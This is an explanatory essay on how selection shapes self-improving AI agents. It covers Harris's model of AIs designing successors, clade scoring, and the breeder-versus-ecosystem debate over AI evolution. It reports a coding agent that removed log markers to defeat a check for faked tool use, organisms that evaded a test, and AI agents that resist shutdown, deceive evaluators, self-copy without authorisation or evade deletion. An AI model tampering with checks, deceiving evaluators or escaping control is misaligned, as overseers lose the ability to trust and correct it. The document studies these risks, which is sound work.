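Here d is the number of traits, and ν is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to peak width. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 0.76 per generation. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide gives 0.90, so selection favors the wider peak. If mutations become a tenth as large, the factors are 1.81 and 0.99, and selection favors the higher peak.

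*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness as a part of fitness, alongside copying speed. It objects to the idea that the less fit win, which the name "survival of the flattest" can suggest. A count of copies in the next generation does not measure robustness if it includes broken copies.

### When AIs design their successors

Harris places all possible AI designs on an infinite tree, because random mutation is a poor model of an AI that deliberately designs its successor. Each design branches to the successors it might produce, and each branch has a probability. No line returns to an earlier design. A design's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its successors.

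Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose each design has only one possible successor, with half its fitness. Fitness then falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because there are no alternatives to select. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design worse successors, but points out that a temporary decline could be a step toward later success.

To predict which lines last, Harris defines a design's lineage exponent as the long-run growth factor of its line per generation. If Z is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z^(1/s) as s grows, if that limit exists. Suppose design X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while design Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. X's line triples once and then stops growing, and Y's line overtakes it by the eighth generation. The exponents are 1 for X and 1.2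 for Y, although X itself is three times as fit as Y.

A design's long-run potential, given by its exponent, can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the design's line is part of the ancestor's line.

Harris then adds a condition called locking. Every design must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever makes exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable design has or approaches. With a maximum of 2 and η = 0.1, the argument goes like this:

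1. Choose a level just below the maximum, such as 1.9.
2. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation, and all their descendants are also locked.
3. An unlocked design with fitness above 1.9 has at most 2 successors per generation, and at least a tenth of them join the locked group. At most 1.8 remain outside it.
4. A design with fitness of 1.9 or less has at most 1.9 successors.
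5. The locked group therefore grows faster than everything else and takes over. The same argument works for any level closer to 2.

Under the weaker condition that each design has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee a long-run growth factor of only η times the maximum, which is 0.2 in this example. Average fitness may also keep rising and falling.

The result depends heavily on the locked copies. A developer could approximate them by always keeping exact copies of earlier agents, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive. But locked copies design nothing new, and in the long run they make up almost the whole population. A design also counts as "reachable" only if the AIs would propose it, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many generations they need to find the good ones.

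Two other assumptions matter for small populations. The model tracks expected numbers, so even a tiny fraction of the population can grow, but in a population of twenty agents, the only copy of the best design can be lost by chance. The model also gives each design a fixed fitness, so it doesn't cover scores from matches against other members of the population. Harris lists further omissions, including communication between AIs, strategic behavior and the merging of code.

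If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer ensures a fit population. New designs that outgrow all the earlier locked copies can keep appearing, and most of their successors can have a fitness of zero. Average fitness then keeps reaching new highs while a large part of the population remains useless.

### Usefulness and deception

Fitness in this model is a share of computing power, which may or may not go to useful systems. Harris treats a design's usefulness to people as partly random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If that average is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average for designs of maximum fitness, which could be low.

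If usefulness has no lower limit, a few harmful programs can outweigh all the others. If one program in a million does 10 million units of harm, it lowers the average usefulness by 10. In Harris's extreme example, usefulness equals the logarithm of fitness, so a single program with zero fitness makes the total minus infinity. Locking makes such programs rare but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

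Harris also considers AIs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. The two parts are inherited independently, and any combination is possible. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts approach their maximum. For instance, if capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 1, a design reaches the highest total of 11 only if it earns the most points for both. Giving deception less weight in the score may slow its spread but does not change the outcome.

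This conclusion depends on the two parts being independent. Suppose instead that each point gained from deception lowers capability by two points, perhaps because both take up space in the same prompt. The highest total is then 10, with no deception. If each point from deception lowers capability by only half a point, the highest total is 10.5, so selection favors deception and makes the AIs less capable.

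As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. AIs would then gain no extra copies by misleading people. Harris concedes that they could still exploit flaws in the task, but the problem is larger than that. The proof doesn't depend on human judgment, so if we replace "deceiving people" with "exploiting flaws in the task", the same theorem shows that exploitation reaches its maximum.

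*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine agent with the perfect score tampered with its test. An automatic check used markers in the agent's log to detect faked tool use, and the agent removed the markers. Ofria's test in Avida was also objective, with no person judging the organisms, and some passed it by reproducing slowly only during the test. Objective criteria can therefore remove the reward for fooling people while still rewarding behavior that hides a fault from a test.

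### Scoring a line of descendants

Developers have also tried to select for long-run success directly. An early version of the problem arose in population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) presented as a way to adjust training settings automatically. Many neural networks train at the same time. At intervals, weak ones copy the weights and settings of stronger ones, then change the settings at random. This produces a changing schedule of settings instead of a fixed one, which the paper described as a strength.

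Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed that selection could produce a schedule that raised accuracy early but left it lower at the end. One of the settings is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Lowering it usually raises accuracy at once, but the best schedules keep it high for much of the training. Networks whose learning rate was lowered early won the comparisons, so their settings spread. On ImageNet, an image recognition test, a network trained on the resulting schedule reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

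Their remedy was to score some networks by how fast they improved in further training, which raised accuracy to 76.5%. The method assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. It also takes extra computing, since 18 of the 50 networks in the largest version were there to run these trials.

Self-improving coding agents face the same problem. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* treats a higher score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent will be better at improving itself, since changing its own code is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that the score is a weak sign of that ability.

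Their system, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, scores an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent X passes 6 tests out of 10, and each of its three children passes 4 out of 10. Agent Y passes 5, and each of its three children passes 7. X's own score is higher, but its clade score is 18/40, or 45%, while Y's is 26/40, or 65%. The system would usually choose Y as the next parent. The choice is partly random so that agents with few results still get a chance.

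Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's way of scoring parents matched the best result among their descendants. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the branch that contained that best result when calculating clade scores. They also compared the final agents after 800 test runs, starting from 40.0% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot:

| System | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
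|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the clade score has a much smaller advantage on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 and 0.41. The lead in final score over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60 and could be due to chance.

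In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the system raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used, up from 34.8%. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to tasks outside the run.

The name also refers to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Wang and colleagues prove that a system could imitate this machine if it knew the true long-run value of every clade. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. The actual system can only estimate each clade's value from the descendants tested so far.

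A clade score takes an agent's descendants into account, but it still uses the same benchmark. If the descendants do well by exploiting a flaw in the tests, the agent gets a higher clade score.

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that suggests what an agent should change, and agents cannot alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system by letting agents edit this procedure too, so children can inherit better ways of making improvements. An agent's own task score may not reflect an edit to the procedure at all, so its descendants' results matter more.

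### When conditions change

So far, a design's fitness has stayed the same from one generation to the next. Lo and Zhao study a case where it varies. In terms of agents, suppose that each one prepares for either refund requests or technical faults, and only one kind of work arrives in each generation. There is a 60% chance that it will be refunds. Agents that prepared for the right kind leave three copies, and the others leave none. A line grows according to how many of its members prepared for each kind:

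| Share preparing for refunds | Average growth in one generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 0 |

The line that always prepares for refunds has the highest average in any one generation, but it dies out the first time technical faults arrive. Growth multiplies over generations, so the long-run rate is a geometric mean. If refunds arrive with probability p and a share f prepares for them, the logarithm of long-run growth is

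p × log(3f) + (1 − p) × log(3(1 − f))

Long-run growth is highest when f equals p, so the best mix of behaviors matches the odds of the environment. This holds only when all agents face the same conditions at the same time. If each agent's work arrived independently, a large line that always prepared for refunds would grow by a factor of about 1.8 every generation, and no mix would do better.

Lo and Zhao then ask how fast a population adapts when the odds change permanently, from 40% to 60% in their main example. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the right mix. They compare three mechanisms by how long it takes to eliminate 99% of the growth lost to the wrong mix:

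| Mechanism | How behavior changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Each line keeps its behavior, and only the lines' shares change | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap per generation, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Agents also try one variant of themselves before learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | Agents try ten variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

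Darwinian adaptation is slow because the line with the right mix starts out rare and has to grow. When learning is inherited, the other line can improve too, so adaptation doesn't require replacing it. Population-based training is Lamarckian in this sense, since copies inherit the weights their parents acquired in training.

The size of these differences depends on the numbers chosen for the model. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, it would no longer guarantee faster long-run adaptation than selection alone. The agent-directed mechanism is also bound to be faster than the Lamarckian one, because the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction.

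Lo and Zhao drop that assumption in a version where the evaluator has the wrong target. Agents approach this target as quickly as they would the right one. Their measured results keep improving, and trying more variants only gets them to the wrong behavior sooner.

Selection can eventually correct the mistake in this model, because the number of copies still depends on what happens in the environment. But the correction is slow if the target is only slightly wrong. Suppose the right mix is 60% and the evaluator's target is 50%. A line with the right mix then has a growth advantage of about 2% per generation, and would take roughly 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. A system that used the same faulty score to choose both parents and variants would lack even this slow correction.

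## Does it matter who controls the copying?

Muir decided which hens bred, whereas the programs in Tierra copied themselves. Systems that copy agents by composite score are closer to Muir's experiment, since people write the score and run the program that makes and deletes copies. Researchers disagree about whether this control is enough to keep selection from making AI systems selfish.

### The argument from competition

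*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that developers' control over copying doesn't stop natural selection from shaping AI systems. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: systems differ, new ones resemble the old ones they build on or imitate, and some spread further than others. Competition then pushes companies and armed forces to adopt whatever works best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so Hendrycks expects it to do better and rivals to adopt similar agents. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete it.

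Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whatever it intends. One of his examples compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one so tied up in daily work that switching it off causes trouble. Suppose the two are equally useful, and customers drop 10% of the first kind each month but only 5% of the second. If the numbers start equal and no new customers join, the second kind makes up 66% of the agents left after a year. A person made every decision to keep or drop an agent, and no customer wanted one that was hard to remove. (The seller might have.)

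Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while the neural networks that replaced such programs are more capable but harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but that doesn't show that selfishness increased. A better test would compare equally capable agents, some with strict limits on what they may do and others with loose ones. If customers, courts and regulators caused the strictly limited agents to spread just as fast, that would be evidence against Hendrycks's argument.

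### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too but has produced many meek, obedient breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. The conditions cover any kind of selection, but the prediction of selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild.

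One test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems meet it because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people can breed dogs to fight or build AI systems for war.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must erode safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers care about safety and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

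Whether AI markets work this way depends on how much of the harm the seller bears. Suppose an agent saves 5 units per job by skipping a check, and one job in 100 fails as a result, costing somebody 1,000 units. The average harm is 10 units per job. An agent that does the check earns more only if the seller bears more than half of that harm through refunds, fines and lost business.

One objection to the comparison with dogs is that an intelligent agent could hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the objection is circular. They argue that selection could produce this selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers failed to respond effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

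Ofria's digital organisms are a partial counterexample to Boudry and Friederich, since they evolved to get past his test even though they had no motives to hide. But the organisms copied themselves, so Ofria never had a breeder's full control. He also eventually found a remedy. A clearer counterexample would be selfish behavior that built up over many generations while people controlled every copy and tried to select against it.

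### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in PNAS. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is a small, contained example of the ecosystem scenario.

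The three researchers think breeding offers less protection with AI than it did with animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might affect whether people can control the AI.

In the breeder's equation, this is a claim about the heritable covariance between ability and controllability. Suppose each has a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.5, and the selection gradient on ability is 1. Ability then rises by 1 per generation and controllability falls by 0.5. Adding a gradient of 0.5 on controllability would hold it steady and reduce the gain in ability to 0.75. A developer can therefore maintain control by accepting slower gains in ability, but only if it measures controllability, and a competitor may not accept the slower gains.

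Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary in July 2026, after making the same case at greater length online. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its ability had little chance to affect control. Agents that write code and use other computers are a better test. If increasingly capable agents with the same access stayed equally easy to restrict and shut down, that would count against the three researchers' view.

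*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) emphasizes that this is difficult to measure. It calls the testing of complex systems "phenotypic", meaning that it shows what a system does but not why, and so can miss rare catastrophic failures. For instance, an agent that fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a disaster. A thousand copies doing 100 tasks a day each would average ten disasters a day.

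Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by their traits without knowing the underlying genetics. This is true, but Boudry and Friederich also mention potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding. Breeding without understanding the mechanism didn't make those potatoes selfish, but it did allow a dangerous by-product.

### Three reasons for a trait to spread

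A trait can spread because the breeder wants it and the score rewards it, because it varies together with something the score rewards, or because it brings an agent extra copies whatever its score. The selection term can show the difference. Suppose that relative fitness is w = w₀ + cS + u, where u stands for copies that an agent gains or keeps outside the scoring rule, relative to the population's average number of descendants. For any trait z,

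Cov(w, z) = c × Cov(S, z) + Cov(u, z)

The first part covers both wanted traits and by-products. The second is zero if the scoring rule accounts for every descendant.

| Why the trait spreads | Example | Can a new score reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The breeder wants it | Obedience in dogs | Yes |
| It goes with something the score rewards | Floppy ears in foxes, wrong answers in the token market | Yes, if some agents still lack the trait |
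| It brings copies outside the score | Parasitism in Tierra | Only by outweighing the extra copies |

Boudry and Friederich are most convincing about the third kind. If agents can't make or protect their own copies, selection can't favor doing so. Their argument is weaker against by-products, because complete control over copying doesn't prevent them. In Harris's model, deception can still reach its maximum even though people hand out all the computing power.

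Hendrycks's lawbreaking agent is a by-product of selection for profit, while the agent that is hard to switch off has an advantage because it survives, whether or not it is more useful. A fine large enough to make lawbreaking unprofitable would remove the first agent's advantage, but the second would keep its advantage until it became easy to switch off.

The distinction also affects the dispute about deception. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as human writers would. Real deception in the biological sense requires a stake, and a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. Copying by composite score can supply that stake, because an agent that misleads the judge may leave more copies, whether or not it wants anything.

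### Where a breeder's control weakens

Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right that people designed the score, but they don't decide case by case which agents to copy. They rely on a measurement, which an agent can tamper with, as one did in that system.

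Automated judges move the decision a step further from people. A fixed judge applies the same preferences every time, but if the judges come from the evolving population, their preferences evolve too. Suppose each judge gives one extra point to agents that share its writing style, and a share p of the population has style X. Agents with style X get p extra points on average and the others get 1 − p, so style X has an advantage of 2p − 1. This is 0.2 points when 60% of the population has style X, and −0.2 points when 40% does. The more common style therefore tends to take over, whether or not it helps anyone. Abilities that the designers measure separately would still count toward the composite score.

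When the score is market income, thousands of buyers do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, particularly when anyone can copy and modify a model. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the company's model may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry compares the buyers to the many farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. The buyers' different aims could pull agents in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type takes over. But this only limits traits on which buyers disagree, and being hard to cancel helps an agent with every buyer. Unlike other scores, income is also something an agent could spend. An agent with access to its earnings and a cloud computing account could pay for its own copies, so copying would no longer depend on anyone else's decision.

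Control is weakest when agents choose their successors. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes a version of this for physical systems such as robots, in which the individuals, rather than a central program, decide when and with whom to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent AI systems would plan their own evolution, so selection would be no blinder than under human breeders.

But deliberate choices can add up to a result that nobody chose for its merits. Suppose there are two equally good types of agent, and every agent appoints one successor. Half the agents are of the first type and always appoint their own type. The other half pick at random from candidates with the same mix of types as the current population. Over the next three generations, the share of the first type rises from 50% to 75%, then 94%, then 99.6%. Favoring one's own type spreads because it secures more places,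 even though it doesn't make the agents any better. If a separate program allocated places by score, this advantage would disappear.

### When control is imperfect

The most general warning from Müller and colleagues is that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The warning appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

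Suppose unauthorized agents each make ten copies and then stop, and a security program deletes 91% of the copies before they can copy themselves. Each agent leaves 0.9 survivors on average, so the line shrinks and eventually dies out. A variant that the program catches only 80% of the time leaves an average of two survivors, so its line can grow. Control can therefore be imperfect, but it has to keep the average below one survivor per agent for every variant that arises.

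Stricter control increases the variant's advantage but gives it far fewer chances to arise. If the program deletes 99% of ordinary copies, an ordinary agent leaves only 0.1 survivors on average, and the variant's advantage grows from about twofold to twentyfold. But the ordinary line then makes only about 1,100 copies before it dies out, down from 10,000. Experience with pests and tumors is also mixed. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* describes a belief among farmers that pesticides stay effective longer when used only to contain a pest. In its analysis of medical treatment, containment sometimes works better than attempted eradication and sometimes fails sooner.

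Boudry accepts that escaped, self-copying AI systems would be hard to eliminate, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems help the defenders. The comparison is reassuring only if defenders can adapt about as fast as the escaped systems.

The two sides also disagree about how soon this could happen. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. The ability makes copying outside the score possible, but the experiments don't show that selection has favored such copying. If unauthorized lines lasted for many generations and became better at avoiding deletion, that would be evidence against Boudry's view that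 the danger is distant. The warning would be less urgent if agents able to copy themselves were widely used for years and no such lines appeared.

Müller and colleagues want regulation now, on the precautionary principle that serious threats justify action before the evidence is certain. Boudry objects that this principle neglects what people lose by forgoing a technology, and gives nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

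Any such rule needs a way to tell when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking five things: whether agents can create new instances, whether changes persist in their successors, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and which outside resources the agents can reach. It would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model changes. If developers also counted every copy, they could compare each agent's number of descendants with the number expected from its score. A persistent excess, beyond what the system's built-in randomness could produce, would be a sign that some agents are gaining copies by means other than their score.
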